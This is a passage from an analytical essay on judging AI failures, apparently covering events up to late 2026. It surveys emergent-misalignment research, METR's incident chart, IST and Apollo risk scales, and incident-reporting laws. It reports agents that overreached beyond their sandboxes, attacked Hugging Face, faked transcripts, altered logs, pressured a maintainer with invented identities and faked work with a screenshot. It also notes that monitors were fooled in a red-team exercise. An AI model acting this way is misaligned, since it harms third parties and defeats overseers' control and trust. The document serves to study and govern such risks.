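Their point about controls applies directly to accidents like Replit's. A test with a harmless cover story would show how much of the alarm over a failure comes from its subject matter. Suppose researchers tell a model both to finish a set of problems and to let itself be shut down, and it sometimes keeps working. The model might waver in the same way if they told it to recommend one dessert and also mentioned that another was better, but that would sound much less sinister. For the Replit agent, a researcher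 could test whether it also ignores a freeze on editing a shopping list.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face has weakened one part of this critique. Many of the experiments that Summerfield and colleagues discussed in 2025 placed a model in a fictional story designed to tempt it, while OpenAI's agents attacked a real company that nobody had set up as a temptation. The other complaints still stand. For harm like the Replit deletion, intention matters less than the critique might suggest, because the data is lost whether the agent panicked or misread a command. Intention still matters for forecasting, because it affects which fixes will work on a successor.

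One test is to give the model a chance to hide what it did. The Kimi investigators let the model choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work, and a narrow review would have missed the workaround. The model chose the narrow review no more often after cheating than after honest work. The investigators concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence that it was working against its users, but they accepted that it might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

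### Looking for the cause in training

A cause in training is the best evidence that a failure will recur, because the same training can produce a class of failures. Ezell and colleagues give the example of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI thought several changes that had each looked beneficial by themselves might have combined to cause the flattery, which no single conversation with the model could have revealed.

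*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a stranger example. Anthropic's testers gave Claude Opus 4.5 fake search results that defamed the company, and the model made up other results instead of reporting the ones it was given. This looked like deception in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic traced it to training that had taught the model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages, which led it to mistake the fake results for such an attack. The post counts this as benign, and the motive probably was, but the behaviour also clearly reflected a disposition that a successor with the same training could share.

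Comparing models from different companies helps narrow down the cause of a failure. If the failure appears in models from many developers, it probably comes from methods they share. If it appears in only one company's models, the cause is more likely something in that company's training. The 13 models in the shutdown experiments differed substantially in how often they resisted shutdown, much as models differ in how often they cheat.

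### When a narrow flaw spreads

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* show that a flaw can be much wider than the failure, whereas the tests so far rest on the assumption that the two are about equally wide. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), an expanded version of work first released in 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training data contained a security weakness and did not mention it. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

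Its behavior also changed outside of coding. On a set of selected questions about ordinary topics, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as praise for Nazi ideas or claims that AI should enslave people, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate rose to about 50% with the more recent GPT-4.1, but weaker models such as GPT-3.5 hardly showed the effect.

The researchers ran control experiments. Training on secure code did not produce the change, and apparently neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. They inferred that the model was learning from the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of reward hacking.

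Anthropic found something similar in training much closer to what it uses for its products. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes this work, which MacDiarmid and colleagues published in November 2025. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the training rewarded answers that passed an automatic check. Reward hacking in this setting led to broader misalignment.

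Inoculation prompting substantially reduced the spread. The developer adds a line to the training prompt saying that the bad behaviour is allowed, for instance that reward hacking is acceptable on these tasks. The model can then learn the behaviour as something it was asked to do, which makes it less likely to behave badly elsewhere. Ordinary safety training afterwards was a less complete fix, and the model was still misaligned in some contexts.

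Dubiński and colleagues tested how thorough such fixes are. They asked standard questions, then repeated them with a cue that resembled the original bad training, such as a request to format the answer as code.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
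| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies the earlier control experiment, which had seemed to show that an innocent reason for the code prevented the spread. Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer personal questions as Hitler would. Most inoculated versions almost never gave Hitler's name as their own under normal conditions, but did so nearly every time the inoculation line appeared. Training the model on its own answers reduced such effects but did not eliminate them.

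Passing a standard test is weak evidence that a flaw is gone unless the test includes cues from the situation where the flaw first appeared. A developer who retrained the Replit agent would need to test it in long sessions with code freezes and live databases, since general questions about honesty could easily miss the problem.

In each experiment, researchers deliberately trained a model on bad behaviour and then found more of it, so the results do not show that every small failure is a sign of a bad character. Someone who sees one insecure line of code, or one deleted database, does not know whether similar training caused it. Betley and colleagues also accept that their questions may not predict harm in practice. The possibility of a bad character should raise a forward-looking grade only when there is evidence that training rewarded the bad behaviour, as OpenAI found after the Hugging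 Face intrusion.

### When failures are random

A model may also fail in ways that follow no pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of this kind by splitting it into two parts:

*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. If the right answer is 10, a model that always outputs 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 16. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 16. The two models have the same mean squared error, but only the first always errs in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

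The researchers tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, with little difference in accuracy.

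In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were as incoherent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

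Hägele and colleagues expect capable systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. The Replit deletion could be such an accident, since it came on the ninth day of Lemkin's experiment. But nobody can split a single event into bias and variance, because both are defined over many attempts.

Random failures still matter to a forward-looking grade, because the harm grows as a model gets more use and permissions, even if it has no plan. But they need different remedies from systematic failures. Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias, and it is little help to an agent that acts in the world, because it can't undo a deletion. Backups and required human confirmation would work better.

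The paper makes an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing. The training goal in its own tasks was a good match for what people wanted. With a faulty goal, the researchers worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a capable model would pursue that goal more accurately. Reward hacking is such a case. In the Hugging Face intrusion, nearly all the agents that had been on the message board for some time joined the attack, which looks far more like bias than scatter. However, they were copying one another, so they do not count as hundreds of independent attempts.

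### What a successor inherits

A successor is usually a new model, so it does not simply carry over the old one's habits. It mainly inherits the training process: the tasks, the programs that score them, the ratings people give, and some text that older models wrote. Some new versions start from an existing model and inherit more directly. The developer has most of the evidence about whether a flaw will persist. As with the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion, training that rewards the wrong behaviour can produce the flaw again in the next model. If the failure came from an accident in one training run, it may never return.

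Anthropic reports substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, including in later Claude models. It also found new concerning behaviours in a wider range of simulated workplaces. Both results fit the idea that a developer can remove a specific behaviour while training keeps producing others. But the new behaviours could also have turned up only because Anthropic searched more widely, which would reveal more problems in any model.

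Holden Karnofsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI, gives one reason why behaviour now may not predict behaviour later, which he calls the lab mice problem. Today's systems may lack the abilities behind the behaviour that researchers most want to study, such as skilful deception, so testing them is like studying human medicine only in mice. In the case of emergent misalignment, a researcher who had tried the insecure-code experiment only on the weaker models would have found almost nothing, and might have concluded that the training was safe.

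The King Lear problem takes its name from Shakespeare's play, in which Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him once he has no power over them. Dung raised the same worry about AI systems, which might behave well only while they have to. Nobody can test this properly, because a test in which people had really lost control would itself be the disaster. The tests described above all take place while people are in charge, so even a perfect record on them wouldn't show how a system would behave if people lost control.

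Both problems can lead a grader to overestimate or underestimate the danger of a more capable successor. A clumsy model may delete a database through a confusion that its successor doesn't have, and a model with a clean record may have a successor that deceives people. Because both problems apply to every AI system, whether or not it has failed, they justify general caution with more capable systems but not grading the Replit deletion higher than any other failure.

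## Three scales that measure how close a failure comes to loss of control

A forward-looking grade depends on a forecast about a system that doesn't exist yet. A grader can avoid most of the forecasting by naming a danger in advance and measuring how close the present failure came to it, regardless of how much harm the failure caused. METR does this for individual incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has a set of warning levels for loss of control, and Apollo Research divides loss of control into degrees. The same event can rank high on one of these scales and low on another.

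### METR's chart

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is an interactive chart of 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. METR collected them for its May 2026 report on the agents that AI companies run internally.

METR is concerned about a "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. To start one, agents would have to gain access that nobody had given them and keep people from noticing. The chart has an axis for each. *Overreach* is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. *Deception* covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide its actions, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence.

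METR grades each incident on both axes in four tiers, according to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the highest it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places the incident within its tier. It judges overreach by how hard the same thing would have been for a human to do, and deception by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the 44 incidents come from Anthropic's safety document for Opus 4.7, so the model helped grade its own record, though only within tiers.

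The agents combined overreach with deception in 25 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it. METR also marks the incidents that came close to what a minimal rogue deployment would require. It judges that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the ability and motive to start one, but could not have kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

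### Distance instead of a forecast

METR's method falls between a present-harm grade and a forward-looking one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could propose a change to a public code project instead. This is Negligible on a present-harm scale unless somebody suffered a loss, but it is clear overreach on METR's axes because the model got past routine security. Graders can reach that result from the record of the event, as with a near-miss in aviation, without estimating whether the next model will do the same or what permissions it will have.

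METR still had to make a judgement about the future when it chose rogue deployment as the danger to measure against. Someone who thinks a rogue deployment would be harmless has little reason to care how close an agent came to one. An agent could also be one step away and never take that step, so distance doesn't measure probability. METR found that agents routinely overreached or deceived people to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The chart has no axis for motive, so two incidents at the same point could justify very different expectations about how a successor would behave.

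The distance to loss of control can also shrink quickly. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Companies can read much of a model's reasoning, but a successor that could plan the same attack without writing it down would be much closer to loss of control, even if its visible behavior were no worse.

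The word "knowingly" in METR's definition of overreach is also difficult to apply. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published a software package that then ran on 15 real systems belonging to people unconnected with the test. According to IST, the model had recognised that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "not okay", but then decided that its environment was staged and went ahead. Whether a grader records a mistake or serious overreach depends on whether they think that belief was sincere or an excuse. Using the chart therefore requires the same uncertain reading of transcripts as any attempt to tell misalignment from error.

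### What the 44 incidents can support

METR picked the cases by hand. Eighteen came from its own capability tests, where staff quickly reviewed more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and chose the most interesting. Another 21 came from Anthropic's safety documents, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which avoids one common complaint about research on deceptive AI.

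The 25 incidents with both overreach and deception are 57% of the total, but this is not an estimate of how often agents that overreach also deceive. Anthropic's 21 incidents don't show that its models behave worse than others, because a company that publishes detailed accounts of its failures will have more incidents on the chart than one that publishes nothing. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

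Many public accounts are also too short to grade with confidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review these investigations, with access to the models, full transcripts and training data. That would give a grader better evidence of what an agent knew and whether training had rewarded the behaviour.

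### IST's warning levels

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. An *indicator* is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an *indication* is documented evidence that it has. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. The six warning levels, numbered 0 to 5, depend on which of these appear together and where they appear (in research or in production, meaning real use).

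| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of production incidents, two or more indicators in the same system, or growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm; systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
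| 5 | Control fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale |

This scheme is partly modeled on Britain's terrorism threat levels, so a level describes the general situation more than any single event. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explained that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening.

On August 6, 2026, IST assigned Level 2 to that summer's Hugging Face intrusion, three break-ins by Claude models, and unsanctioned actions in tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It chose this level because the behaviour had moved from test environments to live systems and every case involved unauthorised acquisition of resources.

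This is hard to reconcile with the table, because IST found two indicators in the Hugging Face case, the other being pursuit of the wrong goal, and two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3. IST also noted that earlier OpenAI models had given up at the same obstacle in the sandbox, and the change looks like the growing sophistication that Level 3 describes. IST was most concerned about a case from AISI's tests, in which an agent invented online identities and used them to press an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. IST counted three indicators in that case, which is one of the conditions for Level 4.

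It is unclear whether a failure must meet all of Level 4's listed conditions. If one were enough, measurable harm alone would put the Replit deletion at Level 4, which can't be the intention. If all are required, the summer's incidents fall short because they were not widespread. Verma's test also counts against Level 4, since people regained control each time. But Level 3 lists its conditions as alternatives, and IST's explanation does not show why the Hugging Face case meets none of them.

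Caution was reasonable in early August, when OpenAI and METR had not yet published their reports and IST still had basic questions, such as what the agents' prompts contained. But Level 2 was probably not a rise. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to assign a level in February, but they reported that researchers had already found indications in production. On that evidence, the world was arguably at Level 2 before any agent broke into Hugging Face. If so, the Level 2 rating is a case of deflation, because the level stayed the same while the evidence became much more serious.

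### Apollo's degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, grade the outcome of an event. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough to put a price on. They placed these on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. From this they derived three degrees:

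- *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The boundary between a Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion. In 2011 the US government set $1 billion as the loss at which a cyberattack on data counts as a national-level event, and Stix and colleagues adjusted this for inflation. They converted dollars to a score from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

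*score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)*

The top of the scale is roughly their estimate of the cost of human extinction. That estimate is the average of two figures, one of which is the world's total wealth. The $1.4 billion boundary falls at 62 on the scale.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" excludes smaller events, including everything AI systems have done so far. This is weak evidence, because people who write about catastrophes rarely describe small ones. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives a better argument for keeping the terms apart, which is that treating all degrees alike risks overreaction to minor failures and poor preparation for serious crises.

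Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence because they had no separate way to measure persistence. A failure that costs little but is hard to stop would therefore score low on both axes. The researchers recommend studying such cases.

Apollo's taxonomy can show that a failure was small, but not whether it was a sign of a larger one, which is the question that matters most to a forward-looking grader. The paper accepts that some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse, but lists as unanswered which Deviations are warning shots, how far anyone can extrapolate from them, and what response they should trigger.

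### A purchase and a break-in

The table compares the July 2026 intrusion with a minor incident taken from Apollo's examples. A user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it made a purchase without asking for consent, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying anything. Apollo classified the purchase, and IST placed the intrusion on its own scale. The other entries are based on each organisation's published criteria, since METR's 44 incidents date from before July and so don't include the intrusion.

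| Scale | Operator's purchase | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Low overreach, no reported deception | Overreach just short of the top; repeated but ineffective attempts at concealment |
| IST | Level 2, if it counts as an indication | Level 2 by IST's placing; Level 3 by the wording of its table |
| Apollo | Deviation | Deviation, unless it cost over $1.4 billion |

Only METR's scale clearly separates the Operator purchase from the July incident. Operator did not break through any security, and a charge on the user's account is easy to notice. If it had only misread the request, the purchase would not belong on the chart. In July, agents took administrator control of internal systems and broke into another company. Their overreach does not reach the top of the scale because they are not known to have resisted a live attempt to stop them, and OpenAI could end the activity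 by stopping the runs.

Deception in the July case is harder to grade. METR found that the agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. The agents also altered some logs, but METR did not see them change the records from which OpenAI produced its transcripts. Graders would place the intrusion higher if they judged what the agents attempted rather than what they achieved.

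The intrusion also shows a weakness in grading failures by how much oversight would have been enough to catch them. Routine monitoring of the agents' reasoning would probably have caught them, which lowers their deception grade. But OpenAI was not monitoring the reasoning in those evaluations, and the break-in succeeded. An aviation analyst, who counts only the barriers in place, would have graded the same conduct as more dangerous.

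IST's levels do not distinguish the two events because they depend mainly on where a behaviour occurs and whether it forms a pattern. Operator was working for an ordinary user, so its purchase is an isolated production incident, which is enough for Level 2. A hundred unwanted purchases with a consistent pattern could reach Level 3 without any agent becoming harder to control.

Apollo's scale puts the two events in the same category because neither did enough damage to reach the next one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and says the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. If, for illustration, the purchase cost $100 and the intrusion $20 million, they would score about 14 and 50. The intrusion would have had to cost 70 times as much to reach the next category.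 Reading these scores as distances would be misleading, because a score of 50 would look like halfway to human extinction.

A separate measure of persistence would have helped here. Agents had a new message board running by July 8, and OpenAI did not begin stopping the runs until July 19. A single cost estimate does not show that the harm was modest but went on for a long time.

OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot", so an event in Apollo's mildest category can still alarm the company responsible for it. METR's axes are one possible way to separate the Deviations that deserve to be called warning shots from those that don't. Testing the axes would require scoring incidents as they happen, then checking whether the kinds that score high recur in a worse form more often than the rest. METR's chart starts the scoring, but 44 hand-picked incidents and one later break-in are too few for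 that check.

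## Reporting rules that count harm not yet done

Companies can ignore the scales that METR, IST and Apollo Research designed, but they must tell the government about any failure that a reporting law covers. If a law counts only harm already done, officials will hear little about the near-misses and small deceptions that matter most to a forward-looking grader.

Two cases help show what each rule covers. The first is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. The second is a harmless deception that METR reported and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) mentions. A model asked to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead of doing the work. Suppose the model was working for its own developer, and somebody noticed the deception before anyone relied on the screenshot.

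### California's four kinds of incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public collection of AI legislation, gives four kinds of incident:

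1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

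A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft, or evades the control of its developer or user.

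The first three kinds all require harm. Even the theft of a model's weights does not count unless it leads to death or injury. The fourth kind depends on what a failure reveals, so a developer may have to report a deception that did no damage if it shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. This is close to a forward-looking grade. The law also defines the risk in terms of a developer's work on "a frontier model", which arguably includes danger from a successor as well as from the model that deceived.

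The fourth kind has an exception for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without it, researchers who set out to make a model deceive them would have to consider a report each time they succeeded. But the exception also means that a developer need not report deception in such an evaluation, even if it reveals a dangerous new skill.

The faked screenshot would not be reportable. It deceived the developer, but it hardly subverted any controls or monitoring, and few people would accept it as evidence that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

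The intrusion is harder to classify. In July, Arnold and Llerena checked it against each element of the fourth kind. They found the deception arguable because the public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had hidden their actions. METR's later finding that some agents falsified records strengthens the case for deception, though those agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer. Arnold and Llerena also thought the exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skills on set tasks, not to attack a real company.

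KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* argues the opposite, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording favours the narrower reading of the exception, since "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. The exception also applies only to the fourth kind of incident, so a death caused by a model during a test would still count.

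Arnold and Llerena expected increased risk to be the hardest element to satisfy. The intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far from mass death or a billion-dollar loss. They added that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential harm, so a loose reading of this element would exclude very little. But the agents had just carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, which is one of the law's three routes to catastrophe.

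State officials decided that no report was due. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings later that month. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so developers there face the same uncertainty.

Even a mandatory report could be very short. The state's form has to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer doesn't have to explain the cause, which a grader would most want to know when judging whether the flaw will persist.

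SB 53 also requires more forward-looking reports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Developers could cite small failures as evidence in these assessments, but they don't have to.

### Serious incidents and near-misses in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report any "serious incident". Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that this means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly results in a serious outcome. The four qualifying outcomes are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The word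 "indirectly" allows for a long chain of causes, but the harm must already have happened.

The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), defines a malfunction as any function that does not perform as intended, with examples such as misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. The faked screenshot would easily qualify. But a malfunction is reportable only if it leads to one of the serious outcomes, so the company would have nothing to report.

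That guidance concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most powerful ones, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies that sign it can meet this and other duties.

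Under the code, if a near-miss suggests that the risks from any of a company's models are unacceptable, the company must reassess its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages those risks. The near-miss may involve another developer's model, if the two models are similar. The reassessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. Companies must also consider near-misses when they list the risks a model could pose. The code's preamble recognises that they should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption.

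These provisions come closer to forward-looking grading than anything in SB 53, because they treat an early failure as evidence about later models. But the company makes the judgement itself, and the provisions on near-misses don't require it to tell the AI Office what happened. The office would see the result only if the company updated its framework, since signatories must send the office any update within five business days of confirming it.

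Companies do have to report serious incidents to the office. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) puts the deadline for a first report at 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The two-day deadline applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to require a report. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Reports must cover the chain of events and the root cause, and a final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

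A company that had signed the code would therefore probably have had to report the July intrusion, though it could have disputed whether the breach was serious. The code covers development before release, so the company could not easily have excluded the unreleased research model. The faked screenshot would count as a near-miss only if it had come close to causing serious harm.

### The OECD's hazards

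The OECD uses the term *AI hazard* for an event that has not yet caused harm but could plausibly lead to an AI incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises the OECD's definition of an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes actual harm.

The intrusion was an incident, because Hugging Face suffered a real breach. OpenAI's June alert about agents scanning its network would have been a hazard. The screenshot might also be a hazard, if the app did something important and a false report about it could plausibly have hurt somebody.

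"Plausibly" is a low bar, and hazards range from trivial to grave, so classifying something as a hazard does not show how serious it is. The category also fits the forward-looking argument imperfectly. If a successor fakes a safety report next year, the same flaw will have produced both that harm and this year's screenshot, but the screenshot will not have led to the harm. The OECD's definitions do not require anyone to report anything. The Commission wants EU incident monitoring to align with the OECD's framework where possible, but the AI Act's reporting duty covers only events that caused harm.

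### A proposal for international escalation

Gomez and colleagues proposed their own framework in April 2026, for deciding when an AI incident needs a response from more than one country. The result is an escalation, which mobilises an international response, an alert, which provides information or support, or no action. Whoever assesses an incident works through eight criteria in order:

1. whether AI helped cause it
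2. whether it falls outside the framework's scope, as military uses might
3. whether it meets a condition for immediate escalation
4. whether it belongs to a pattern of related events
5. what kind of harm it did, and how severe that was on a five-level scale
6. whether containing it requires countries to work together
7. whether it did irreversible harm with effects beyond one country
8. whether it was a near-miss that revealed a poorly controlled risk relevant to other developers or countries

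The third criterion does the most to let incidents qualify without proof of harm. Its conditions include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a system that has evaded its developer's control. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that there is little time to intervene in such cases, and that the developer who sees the first step usually cannot see the harm that follows.

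Small failures can also count under the fourth criterion, which lets an assessor group minor events that share a cause and happen within a set period, then rate their combined harm. The cause can be a common model or dataset, or similar behaviour in several companies' models. An incident that gets past all the earlier steps can still lead to an alert under the eighth.

The researchers chose these criteria from 27 candidates. They left out intention because responders can rarely establish it when they first assess an incident. SB 53, by contrast, gives a developer 15 days to decide whether its model used deceptive techniques.

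In a trial on ten real incidents, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One alert was for a coding agent that researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin led to no action because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The first criterion can therefore exclude a frightening near-miss before anyone considers what it reveals. The sample is small, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might judge the incidents differently.

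The July intrusion would probably lead to escalation at the third step, before anyone had counted the damage, because the agents had left their sandbox and attacked a company without OpenAI's knowledge. Even if OpenAI could have stopped the runs at any time, and so had not really lost control, the eighth criterion would justify an alert because other companies run similar tests. The faked screenshot would lead to no action. If many developers found the same habit, an assessor could group the cases, but their combined harm would still be tiny. None of the criteria concerns what a more capable successor would do.

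### Why laws ask for harm

Lawmakers have good reasons to prefer harm as the test. Harm is easier to prove, because investigators can document a death or a repair bill, while an increase in risk depends on a forecast that a company's lawyers can dispute. Speculative risks are also hard to legislate about. In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress dismissed the concerns behind SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, as "hypothetical", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the July intrusion.

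Requiring harm also makes reporting more consistent, because two companies facing the same event should agree on whether to report it. The disagreement over SB 53's exception for evaluations suggests that they might not agree about the fourth kind of incident. But some harms are just as hard to judge. Gomez and colleagues doubt that anyone under time pressure could decide whether an event had breached EU obligations on fundamental rights, and they recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand.

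Such rules would also burden companies and officials. If developers had to report every case of cheating, even the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests would generate thousands of reports per million runs. Gomez and colleagues warn that an overly broad definition would overwhelm the people who handle the reports. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

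A harm test saves work, but it also leaves out evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma behind SB 53. Rules made too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. The law is supposed to ease this dilemma by generating evidence about AI risks for later policy, but its definition of an incident works against that aim. Governments would hear about an incident that killed 50 people even without a reporting law. Arnold and Llerena also object that developers must establish an increase in risk before reporting, when the reports are supposed to help establish it.

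The missing reports would also be the hardest to replace, because developers usually see a hazard first and have the least incentive to disclose it. Outsiders who could assess the harm don't know it happened. KQED observed in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could tell how often models had broken out at companies that chose not to mention it. Without those cases, a grader can't work out how often a small failure precedes a serious one.

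Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies file brief reports on a wide class of events, including unexpected ones and those that show a safety failure or advanced ability in biology or hacking. Only a narrower class would require detailed disclosure. Many reports could be periodic, and companies could combine and anonymise them. This would do more to reduce the reporting burden than to make reports consistent, since people will disagree about what was unexpected. For grading failures by what more capable systems would do, the main advantage is that a company could report a failure without first deciding how dangerous it was.

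California may move in this direction. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked for a stricter law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 18, 2026) recommends expanding safety incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. These are recommendations, so developers must still apply the 2025 definition.

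## The Loss of Control Observatory, grade inflation and alarm fatigue

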